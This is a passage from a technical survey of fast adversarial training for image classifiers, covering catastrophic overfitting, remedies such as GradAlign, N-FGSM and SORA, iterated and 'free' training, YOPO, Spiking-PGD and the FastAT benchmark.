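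In their CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 16/255, the sign patterns of the perturbations formed separate groups for the different classes before the collapse. Afterwards the groups overlapped completely, which they take as a sign that the gradient now comes mainly from a separate pathway through the network that responds to the attack. The overlap is hard to reconcile with a trigger that reveals the class, unless only a small part of the pattern reveals it. In a more direct test, they added a loss term that rewards perturbations for differing from the running average of their class. Without the term, random-start FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10. With it, accuracy was 33.99% under PGD-10 but only 14.76% under AutoAttack. This supports the idea that shared patterns contribute to the collapse, though the term may have stabilised training in some other way.

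The comparison also suggested repairs from the backdoor literature. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped briefly, but the collapse returned. According to the same paper, penalizing weights far from their layer's average kept training stable.

The newest explanation, by Pan, is that the weights drift out of the region where the network is robust because the training loss hardly changes in that direction, so its gradient does little to bring them back. Alongside the current weights w, Pan kept a running average w̄ that moves 0.05% of the way towards w at each update. The averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse. Pan then tested mixtures w̄ + α(w − w̄), with α from 0 to 1. For checkpoints after the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69–77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%.

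The path may be less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of each target evenly over the ten classes. The loss then cannot fall below about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.8, a 7.5% change is about a sixth of the range between those two values. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the FGSM loss did fall during the collapse.

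These explanations largely describe the same event, and one network can have misaligned gradients, a trigger-like pattern and drifting weights at the same time. They disagree about the cause. Epsilon overfitting and the backdoor account imply that the collapse lowers the training loss, so the optimiser moves towards it, whereas Pan measured no improvement in the training loss. The cause is still unsettled, but several repairs work anyway.

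### GradAlign: penalising disagreement between gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measurement into a penalty. GradAlign adds this term to the FGSM training loss:

λ · E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. Lowering the penalty keeps the loss close to linear within the ball.

The penalty contains gradients, so computing the weight update requires differentiating through a backward pass (double backpropagation). Training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. The penalty's coefficient λ also has to grow with the radius. On CIFAR-10 it went from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255, although any value from 0.25 to 4 came close to the best result at 16/255.

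The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a PreAct ResNet-18 trained without early stopping, averaged over five random seeds. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, at the same radius as in training.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| "Free" training | 45.90% | 0.00% |
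| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Training with two attack steps (PGD-2) can still collapse. At a radius of 16/255, some PGD-2 runs collapsed and others did not, which gave the result a standard deviation of 14 points. GradAlign prevented collapse at that radius but did not help at 8/255, where PGD-2 was already stable. FGSM with GradAlign remained stable both in runs of up to 200 epochs and at a radius of 32/255, though clean accuracy at that radius was only 23%.

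On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, collapse occurs at smaller radii. At a radius of 8/255, random-start FGSM training ended with zero robust accuracy. GradAlign prevented the collapse and reached 42.08%, but this was still about five points below PGD-2 and ten below PGD-10.

Two older penalties, combined with FGSM training, also prevented collapse at 8/255. One limits the size of the gradient, and the other limits how much the gradient changes between the clean image and its FGSM version. At 16/255, the first reached 13.64%, with large differences between runs, and the second reached 25.38%. Several penalties on the gradient help, which is good evidence that the bending of the loss surface is one cause of the collapse.

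### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues left the loss as it was and changed the training perturbation. Their method, N-FGSM, draws every entry of η uniformly from −k to k and then computes

x_train = x + η + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

By default, the noise bound is k = 2ε and the step size is α = ε. The noise can therefore exceed the radius, and the result is not clipped back into the ball around x. Suppose ε is 8, a colour value starts at 100 and the noise adds 14. Without clipping, the attack always moves the value by the full 8, to 122 if the gradient points up or to 106 if it points down. Clipping to the interval from 92 to 108 would reduce the 122 to 108, so the two outcomes would differ by only 2 instead of 16 and the attack would have little effect.

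N-FGSM needs the same number of passes as FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, over radii up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. They used three seeds per setting and the same 50-step PGD test with ten restarts. Earlier repairs failed at various points:

- Random-start FGSM training failed at 8/255 on both CIFAR sets and at 6/255 on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 radius must be close to the limit, since the same paper also reports 46.08% for this method at 8/255 and zero at 12/255.
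- "Free" training collapsed on all three datasets at larger radii, and so did PGD-2 on the two where they tested it, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.
- MultiGrad, which perturbs a pixel only if gradients from several random starts agree on its direction, collapsed in some settings despite its higher cost.
- ZeroGrad, which leaves pixels with small gradients unchanged, stayed stable with a suitable threshold but was less robust than N-FGSM.

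N-FGSM avoided collapse on all three datasets and matched or exceeded GradAlign with about a third of the compute. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) later found broadly similar results in an independent comparison. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM reached 45.17% accuracy under AutoAttack and GradAlign reached 45.75%, but N-FGSM took less than a fifth of the training time.

Larger steps need more noise to prevent collapse. With the noise size k fixed at ε = 8/255, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, and a step of 1.5ε gave 0%. Training without noise also collapsed at larger steps. Noise alone reduced clean accuracy only slightly but gave no significant robustness.

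N-FGSM avoids collapse even though its perturbations are larger than those of plain FGSM. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, N-FGSM changes a colour value by a root-mean-square amount of about 12.2 at ε = 8, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. These larger perturbations do not contradict the linearity account, because the loss surfaces of N-FGSM networks looked as smooth as those of GradAlign networks. De Jorge and colleagues suggest, but did not prove, that strong noise has a similar effect to an explicit penalty.

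N-FGSM's defaults needed changing in a few cases. On SVHN at 12/255, the noise had to rise to 3ε. With a wider network, the noise had to be 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and a smaller step worked better on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. De Jorge and colleagues found no competitive hyperparameters for GradAlign with the wider network on SVHN at 6/255 and above. The gap between N-FGSM and PGD-10 grew with the radius.

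Two studies disagree about whether a random start prevents collapse on ImageNet. At a perturbation radius of 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.08% robust accuracy, while FGSM with a random start kept 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the reverse at the same radius, with 20.6% for plain FGSM and 0.1% with the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with other seeds because of the compute required, so chance may explain some of the difference.

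### SORA: adapting the step to the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues adjust the length of the step during training. Their measure of curvature, PertAlign, resembles GradAlign's cosine but compares the two ends of the attack step:

PertAlign = cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η + δ, y) )

Here η is the random start and δ is the attack step. The attack already computes the first gradient. The weight update already runs a backward pass for the attacked image, and continuing that pass through the first layer to the pixels gives the second gradient. PertAlign is only a measurement, so it doesn't need the double backpropagation that GradAlign uses to change the weights and keep its cosine high.

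For a small step of size α in direction v, a Taylor expansion gives

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖², where h = Hv / ‖g‖

H is the matrix of second derivatives, g is the gradient, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. Hv describes how the gradient changes along the step, and only the part at right angles to g changes the gradient's direction. PertAlign therefore falls when the surface's curvature makes the second gradient point in a different direction from the first.

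SORA, the training method, uses the same two gradients to choose a step size. Let p be the sign of g and g′ the gradient at the end of the step. The slope along the attack direction is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p · g′ at the end. With r = p · g′ / ‖g‖₁ as the ratio of the two, a quadratic loss that curves downwards has its peak at

α* = α / (1 − r)

In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 6 at the start and −10 after a step of 8. The ratio is −1.67, and the formula gives 8 / 2.67 = 3, which is exactly where the loss peaks.

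In practice, the method approximates this rule. It replaces the numerator with a constant of 0.02 (about 5/255), limits the step to 2ε and uses a moving average of r from earlier batches so that it never has to repeat an attack. At ε = 8/255, it shortens the step once the slope at the end falls below about 68% of the slope at the start. It then gives each colour value its own random step between zero and α* and does not clip the perturbation to the ball.

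Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA against 11 single-step methods on six datasets and several architectures. They used one set of hyperparameters for SORA throughout and published settings for the other methods. Two of the datasets contain medical images. One of these, PathMNIST, contains small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and single-step training collapses on it more readily than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All results in the table are for a PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255.

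| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

AAER penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than before the attack. Models trained with AAER or N-FGSM lost nearly all their robustness on PathMNIST, so stability on the CIFAR datasets does not guarantee stability on other datasets.

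The size of SORA's lead on PathMNIST calls for caution, because Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to set the two constants that control the step size. Raising the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 cut PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%. They also searched for better settings for some rival methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere. They did not use ImageNet-100 to set the constants, and SORA's lead in robustness was much smaller there, 1.4 points over AAER and 3.0 over N-FGSM, though its lead in clean accuracy was about eight points.

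On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step size from the method cut PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step sizes hardly changed it (45.35%). This fits better with the steps having been too long for the curvature than with their having been too uniform.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest permitted step for almost all of training, so it behaved much like a fixed method that adds noise and leaves the step unclipped. Its accuracy under PGD-10 at a batch size of 128 was 48.64%, close to N-FGSM's 48.73%. Adapting the step length is most useful on unfamiliar data, where the curvature may be less favourable and tuning would use up the compute that a single-step attack saves.

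### A quadratic bound on the loss

You and Lee keep the attack and replace the loss used for the weight update. Let z be the network's output scores for the clean image and z′ the scores for the attacked one. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores and its curvature is at most ½, so the loss on the attacked image cannot exceed

L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

Training on this bound lowers the clean loss and penalises any change in the scores, especially changes that raise the loss. It needs an extra forward pass for the clean image but no double backpropagation.

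On CIFAR-10, the bound raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% for N-FGSM and from 45.75% to 47.33% for GradAlign. For random-start FGSM, it lowered robust accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48% and clean accuracy from 84.32% to 71.13%. You and Lee attribute this drop to the method's poor perturbations. The bound holds only for the perturbation the attack finds, so it cannot compensate for an attack that fails to find high-loss perturbations.

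These results provide little evidence about whether the bound prevents collapse, because You and Lee kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy from each run. Even if a run collapsed late in training, they would still have kept a robust network from an earlier epoch. Current evidence supports using the bound only alongside a method that is already stable.

### Detecting a collapse

A short PGD attack can miss a collapse, as FGSM does. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke the same network.

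A PGD-10 check on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch is more reliable and takes fairly little compute. In the units of the first section, each image takes ten attack steps at 2 units each and a forward pass at 1, so a check takes 21,000 units. An epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images takes 245,000 units, so the check adds about 9%, or less if it uses fewer images. But the collapse can be complete within 75 batches, so a check once per epoch usually detects it only afterwards.

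Two measurements change in the batches before collapse. Pan measured the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, which fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. Each measurement requires running a PGD attack. PertAlign takes almost no extra compute. In the run that Teymourian and colleagues show, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD.

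Even measuring accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images can fail to reveal a collapse. In one of Pan's runs, that accuracy stayed at 59.2% while accuracy under PGD-50 on the test images fell to 25.6%.

### Stopping early or going back

The simplest response to a collapse is to keep the last robust checkpoint. That checkpoint comes from an unfinished run, usually while the learning rate is still high, and the rest of the training budget brings no benefit. At 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 36.35% robust accuracy from plain FGSM training with early stopping, about nine points less than from the same training with a step size of 7/255. At 16/255, random-start training with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10.

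Clean accuracy often drops more. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, the best checkpoint had 54.69% clean accuracy with a random start but only 30.83% with FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from perturbations of earlier epochs. Choosing the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy can also select a collapsed network. In two of Pan's runs, the selected network had about 92% clean accuracy and 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

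Pan's alternative is to reset the network to the averaged weights when PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, and then continue training. In healthy runs, accuracy never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. With a threshold of 10 points, one run was reset an epoch later, after the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and it ended at 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%.

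The reset works only if the average itself stays robust. It did for Pan's own training method, which penalizes differences between clean and attacked outputs and needs three forward passes per update. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of that method collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed when resets were enabled. However, only one of the four runs with resets enabled triggered one, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. For plain FGSM training, the average drifted along with the weights, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.34% with resets.

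## Iterated attacks and ways to reuse their computation

Iterated attacks make training less prone to collapse, but each extra step uses more of the compute budget. Someone training on a fixed budget therefore has to choose how many steps to run, and whether to save compute by stopping some attacks early or reusing parts of their computation.

### Why several small steps find higher loss

The sign of a gradient entry tells the attack which way to move a colour value, but the right direction can change once the other values have moved. Suppose that changing two colour values by a and b changes the loss by

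4a + b − 0.3ab

and that ε is 8. Both slopes are positive at the start, so FGSM raises both values by 8, and the loss rises by 20.8. PGD with steps of 2 also begins by raising both. Once a has reached 4, the slope for b is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, and the attack starts to lower b. After seven steps a is 8, b is −6 and the loss has risen by 40.4. The eighth step takes b to −8 and the rise to 43.2, the most that the limits allow, and further steps change nothing.

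Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard training attack in 2017. They used seven steps of 2 at ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3 for MNIST. They used Danskin's theorem to argue for a strong attack. If the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum, the weight gradient at the attacked image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss over the whole ball. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network and PGD, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during their training.

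In 20 runs of an iterated attack from random points around the same image, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss rise and then flatten after a small number of steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports the same pattern for 20-step attacks, but the loss rose much more slowly on adversarially trained networks than on an ordinary one.

### Step size, random starts and restarts

An attack with K steps of size α can move a colour value by at most Kα. Seven steps of 2 can move it by up to 14, almost the full width of the interval from −8 to 8. Three steps of 2 can move it by only 6, too little to reach the edge of the ball from the original image.

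Larger steps can therefore make up for some of the missing ones. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) compares a CIFAR-10 network trained on seven steps of size 2 with one trained on two steps of size 8. The seven-step network had 47.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 47.2% under 100-step PGD, while the two-step network had 46.7% and 46.2%. In the units of the first section, an update takes 17 units with seven steps and 7 with two, so the two-step attack used 59% less compute and lost about one point of robust accuracy. However, large steps cannot settle on a peak that lies between the points where they land.

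A random start makes the attack search a different part of the ball each time. Mądry and colleagues found that the peaks reached from different starts had similar losses but lay about as far apart as random points in the ball. Restarting the attack several times on one batch would multiply the computation, and they saw no benefit in doing so during training because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

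Restarts are more useful in testing than in training, because one successful attack is enough to count a test image as fooled. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy under a 40-step attack with one start. Using 20 starts lowered accuracy to 90.4%, while using 100 steps with one start lowered it only to 91.8%. With 100 steps and 20 starts, accuracy was 89.3%.

### How robustness grows with the number of training steps

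In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different lengths. In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the clean accuracy and times are for the larger network, a Wide ResNet-34.

| Training attack | Robust, PreAct ResNet-18 | Robust, Wide ResNet-34 | Clean, Wide ResNet-34 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
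| PGD-3 | 32.51% | 39.18% | 90.07% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 37.78% | 43.85% | 89.65% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 41.61% | 47.04% | 87.30% | 2,713 |

Each additional step took about 225 minutes on the larger network. Robust accuracy rose by 2.3 points per step from three steps to five, but by only 0.6 points per step from five to ten. Clean accuracy fell a little faster between five and ten steps than between three and five.

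In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 results at the same radius, by contrast, PGD-2 was already within 1.6 points of PGD-10. The step size may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used steps of 2/255 for their own method, and if their PGD-3 did too, its three steps could cover at most 6/255, less than the radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues adapted Mądry and colleagues' code and measured 17.08% robust accuracy after PGD-2 training and 22.76% after PGD-7. If they kept the original step size, two steps would again have been too short to cover the radius.

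The gain on CIFAR-10 thus flattens somewhere between five and ten steps of 2/255, or after about two steps if each is nearly as long as the radius. Other settings need more steps:

- On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured 42.39% accuracy under PGD-40 after training with 5 steps, 77.00% with 10 and 96.56% with 40. At Mądry and colleagues' step size of 0.01, five steps would move a pixel by only 0.05.
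- *TAET* (2025) deals with long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 19.77% with 5 training steps to 31.17% with 10, while an epoch went from 54 seconds to 85. Accuracy under some weaker attacks kept rising up to 30 steps, but an epoch then took 208 seconds, and the paper settles on 10.
- *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) tests with 2,000-step PGD. Cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 10 lowered robust accuracy by anywhere from 1.4 to 19.7 points, depending on the rest of the training strategy. With 5 steps, two strategies were left with almost no robustness, while the sturdier ones lost little.

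The value of extra steps also depends on the size of the perturbations used in testing. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) limits the overall length of a perturbation (its ℓ₂ norm) rather than the change to each pixel. Networks trained with one-step attacks were more accurate than those trained with seven-step attacks when the test perturbations were small, and less accurate when they were large.

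### Stopping the attack early

A fixed number of steps gives every image the same amount of compute, even if the first step already changes the network's prediction. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead decide when to stop the attack for each image separately. They call the method friendly adversarial training (FAT) and its attack PGD-K-τ. Before each step, the attack checks whether the network misclassifies the current image. Once the image is misclassified, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. If that never happens, it runs for all K steps. With τ = 0, an image that the network already gets wrong goes into training unaltered, and with τ = K the method is ordinary PGD training.

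FAT thus changes the inner maximisation into a search for a low-loss perturbation among those that make the network confidently wrong. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that a full attack can push an image so far past the decision boundary that it lands among the images of another class. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, PGD-20 heavily mixed the features of the two classes, while the early-stopped attack kept them mostly separate. In their experiments, robust accuracy stopped rising once τ exceeded about 2, but clean accuracy kept falling.

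The saving is largest early in training. An image that the attack fools after three steps takes 9 units, compared with 23 for a PGD-10 update. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues saw the average number of steps jump each time they lowered the learning rate. There is no saving on images that withstand the whole attack, so if half of the images withstand all ten steps, the average can't fall below five steps. These measurements are of backward passes per image, and a lower count shortens running time only if the program removes finished images from the batch instead of waiting for the slowest.

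### Strengthening the attack during training

FAT makes the attack longer as the network improves, but one can also set such a schedule by hand. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) raises the number of PGD steps over the course of training. Dynamic adversarial training (DAT) measures how close the attack has come to a local maximum and requires it to get closer at later stages. If a schedule raised the number of steps evenly from 0 to 10, the average update would take 13 units instead of 23, or 43% fewer.

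Zhang, Xu and colleagues compare the accuracy of these methods but not their training time. They report figures for a Wide ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255, and they took those for the first three methods from earlier work.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed length | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| CAT | 77.43% | 46.06% |
| DAT | 85.03% | 48.70% |
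| FAT, training radius 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| FAT, training radius 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |

At equal radius, FAT gained two points of clean accuracy over ordinary PGD training and almost no robustness. The four-point gain in the last row also depends on doubling the training radius. Early stopping made that larger radius possible, since ordinary PGD training deteriorated sharply at large radii in the same study. Combined with the TRADES loss at 8/255, early stopping raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 56.61% to 55.98%. None of these tests used AutoAttack, so differences of a point or less are somewhat uncertain.

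### "Free" training

PGD training discards the weight gradients from every pass but the last. Shafahi and colleagues use them all. Their "free" training gets both a weight update and an attack step from the same backward pass:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero at the start of training.
2. Take a batch of images x and run one forward and one backward pass on x + δ, keeping the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the images.
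3. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
4. Replace δ with δ + ε · sign(image gradient), and clip every entry to the interval from −ε to ε.
5. Go through steps 2 to 4 on the same batch m times in all, then carry δ over to the next batch.

Computing the image gradient adds little work, because an ordinary backward pass already computes input gradients for every layer except the first. But the attack is less precise than PGD. It uses a gradient from before the weight update, so it is always one update behind the network. Since δ starts at zero and moves in steps of ε, each entry can only be −ε, 0 or ε. The first pass on a new batch also uses a perturbation made for other images.

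Replaying a batch takes as much compute as training on a new one. With m = 8, one run through the data takes 24 units per image, the same as eight standard epochs, so the method divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total constant. Teymourian and colleagues, for example, trained for 10 epochs with m = 8, which gives as many weight updates as 80 standard epochs. The attack is "free" only compared with a standard run of that length. Wong and colleagues point out that the original CIFAR-10 training still amounted to more than 200 epochs and took over 10 hours.

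The method also trains the network on the same images m times in a row, which may make it forget others. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replaying batches in training without an attack. Clean accuracy dropped slightly for small m and drastically for large m. Their main results with the attack are for a Wide ResNet-32, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-20.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
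|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free", m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 69.20% | 15.37% |
| "Free", m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 65.28% | 20.64% |
| "Free", m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 62.13% | 25.88% |
| "Free", m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 59.27% | 25.15% |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 59.87% | 22.76% |

Every "free" run took 767 to 816 minutes, about a seventh of the time for PGD-7. With m = 8, the method was slightly more robust than PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 and three points more robust on CIFAR-100. However, the PGD runs followed the 2017 recipe. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's later comparison on a smaller network, "free" training was about four points behind PGD-10.

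"Free" training was also less accurate than PGD training on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. With m = 4, a ResNet-50 reached 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under PGD-100 in 3,016 minutes, while PGD-2 training reached 64.1% and 36.3% in 10,435 minutes. "Free" training of a larger network, ResNet-152, closed almost all of that gap, with 64.4% and 36.0%. It took roughly 7,200 minutes, about 2.4 times as long as the ResNet-50. The best m was smaller than on CIFAR. At ε = 2/255, robust accuracy was 36.3% with m = 2, 43.4% with m = 4 and 40.0% with m = 8.

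"Free" training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts it for its adversarially trained models.

### YOPO: repeating only the first layer

The perturbation enters a network through the first layer only. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues derive their method, YOPO ("you only propagate once"), from this fact and from optimal control theory, but the chain rule is enough to explain it. If f₀ is the first layer, the gradient for the perturbation is

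∇_δ L = p · ∇_δ f₀(x + δ)

where p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p requires a pass through the whole network, while the other factor needs only the first layer. YOPO-m-n computes p with a full pass, keeps it fixed for n attack steps, and does this m times per batch. It adds up the weight gradients from the m rounds and then updates the weights once. YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 attack steps per batch with about five full passes.

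How much the inner steps contribute depends on the first layer. If it is a plain convolution, its output is a linear function of the pixels, so ∇_δ f₀ is constant. Because p is also fixed, all n steps go in the same direction and are equivalent to one step n times as long, with clipping. YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 would then be the same attack as five steps of 6/255. If the first layer includes a non-linearity, such as a ReLU, the direction can change between steps.

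On the Wide ResNet-34, YOPO-5-3 reached 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20 after 476 minutes of training, while PGD-10 training reached 47.04% after 2,713 minutes. YOPO-3-5 took 299 minutes and reached 43.04%. Only part of this speed-up comes from attacks that need less computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimated that an epoch of YOPO-5-3 takes about as much computation as an epoch of PGD-5, which took 1,574 minutes in total. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from training for fewer epochs, which they expected to be possible because YOPO uses the weight gradients from all of its full passes. On MNIST, YOPO-5-10 reached 96.27% robust accuracy, close to PGD-40's 96.56%, in about a fifth of the time.

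YOPO with n = 1 is nearly the same as "free" training, except that it updates the weights only at the end of a batch. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran "free" training with m = 8 on the same network and got 47.00% in 667 minutes. Shafahi and colleagues then got 48.03% with m = 10 and YOPO's batch size, so the two methods are about equally robust. YOPO took less time, but its speed advantage is less certain because the comparison used each method's own code.

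### Spiking-PGD: recomputing a layer only when its input changes

As an attack converges, successive steps repeat much of their computation. Hou and colleagues measured how much the activations, the values passed between layers, changed from one PGD step to the next. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the first change was between 1% and 9% of the activations' size, depending on the layer. After a few steps, the change between steps was below 1% in every layer.

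Their method, Spiking-PGD, starts from a budget C_total for one attack of at most T steps. The usual way to stay within the budget is to stop after S steps:

maximise L(x_{S+1}, y) over S, subject to Σ_{t≤S} C_t ≤ C_total

where C_t is the cost of step t. Hou and colleagues instead decide separately for every step t and layer l whether to compute the layer (δ_{t,l} = 1) or reuse its previous output (δ_{t,l} = 0):

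maximise L(x_{T+1}(Δ), y) over Δ, subject to Σ_t Σ_l C_{t,l} δ_{t,l} ≤ C_total

Here Δ is the table of all these choices, and C_{t,l} is the amount of computation layer l uses at step t. Stopping after S steps is the special case in which every δ_{t,l} is 1 up to step S and 0 afterwards. This table uses the same amount of computation as stopping early and produces the same final image, provided that a step with no computation leaves the image unchanged. The best choice of layers is therefore at least as good as the best choice of S, though a practical method may not find it. With 18 layers and ten steps there are 2¹⁸⁰ possible tables, and testing each one would require running the attack.

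Spiking-PGD uses a simple rule instead. It computes every layer in the first step. After that, it recomputes a layer only if the layer's input a_t has changed enough since the previous step:

‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖ / ‖a_t‖ ≥ ρ

The threshold ρ sets the trade-off between computation and accuracy. At ρ = 0.03, the attack reuses a layer's old output if the layer's input has changed by 2%, but recomputes it if the input has changed by 4%. For a linear layer A, the exact new output is the old output plus A(a_t − a_{t−1}), so reusing the old output omits only the second term, which is usually small when the input has barely changed.

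Reuse causes a problem in the backward pass. The software treats the stored output as independent of the current input, so the gradient through that layer is zero and gives the attack no direction. Hou and colleagues substitute a surrogate gradient, which multiplies the gradient at the stored output by the transpose of A, as if the program had just computed the layer. The attack was much weaker at low budgets without this surrogate. With the surrogate included, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD for the same counted computation on three image datasets. According to Hou and colleagues' conference slides, AutoAttack did worse than the other attacks at an equal budget because it needs far more computation to reach full strength.

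### The 30% figure

The 30% budget that Hou and colleagues report for adversarial training comes from experiments with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Some runs kept ρ constant. Others started it at 0.1 and lowered it to zero, so the attack took little computation at first and was exact at the end. Larger values of a parameter λ lowered ρ faster. The last column gives the share of full-precision operations the attack carried out.

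| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | 80.18% | 48.75% | 100% |
| Constant, ρ = 0.025 | 80.52% | 48.78% | 45.2% |
| Constant, ρ = 0.03 | 81.38% | 45.37% | 32.1% |
| Constant, ρ = 0.05 | 86.48% | 37.59% | 14.3% |
| Falling, λ = 1 | 85.25% | 43.66% | 28.4% |
| Falling, λ = 2 | 82.33% | 47.45% | 44.1% |
| Falling, λ = 3 | 81.09% | 48.88% | 55.7% |

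The paper's main text attributes the saving to λ = 2 and reports that it used under 30% of the operations, but the detailed results in the appendix put the figure at 44.1%. The falling schedule that did use less than 30% was λ = 1, which lost five points of robust accuracy but gained five points of clean accuracy. Matching ordinary PGD took about 45% of its operations, and a constant threshold did this at least as well as a falling one. Constant thresholds are hard to set, however, since raising ρ from 0.025 to 0.03 reduced accuracy by more than three points.

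Hou and colleagues count operations and give no running times, and the saving they report covers the attack but not the weight update. The share of 14.3% at ρ = 0.05 is one-seventh, which suggests that the training attack had seven steps and computed only the first in full. An ordinary update would then take 17 units. The surrogate gradient still requires a multiplication in every reused layer, so reuse seems to save the forward product but not the backward one. In that case, a share of 44.1% leaves about 13 of the 17 units, a saving of 23%. If the program could avoid the backward product too, about 9 units would remain. A real program would also have to store each layer's previous input and output and compare the inputs at every step.

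## Single-step and iterated training compared under the same conditions

Results from different papers are hard to compare because their networks, training schedules and tests differ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured 41.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training a PreAct ResNet-18 with PGD-10, while Wong and colleagues measured 50.69% with the same type of network and only seven attack steps. That nine-point difference is larger than most gaps between single-step and iterated training. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark, released in April 2026, to remove such differences in setup.

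### What the benchmark holds constant

Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 training methods in one codebase. With each method, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, for 100 epochs at a radius of 8/255, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batch size. They allowed no extra or synthetic data. Top entries on public leaderboards often use larger networks and hundreds of millions of generated images, so it is hard to tell how much the training method contributes to their results.

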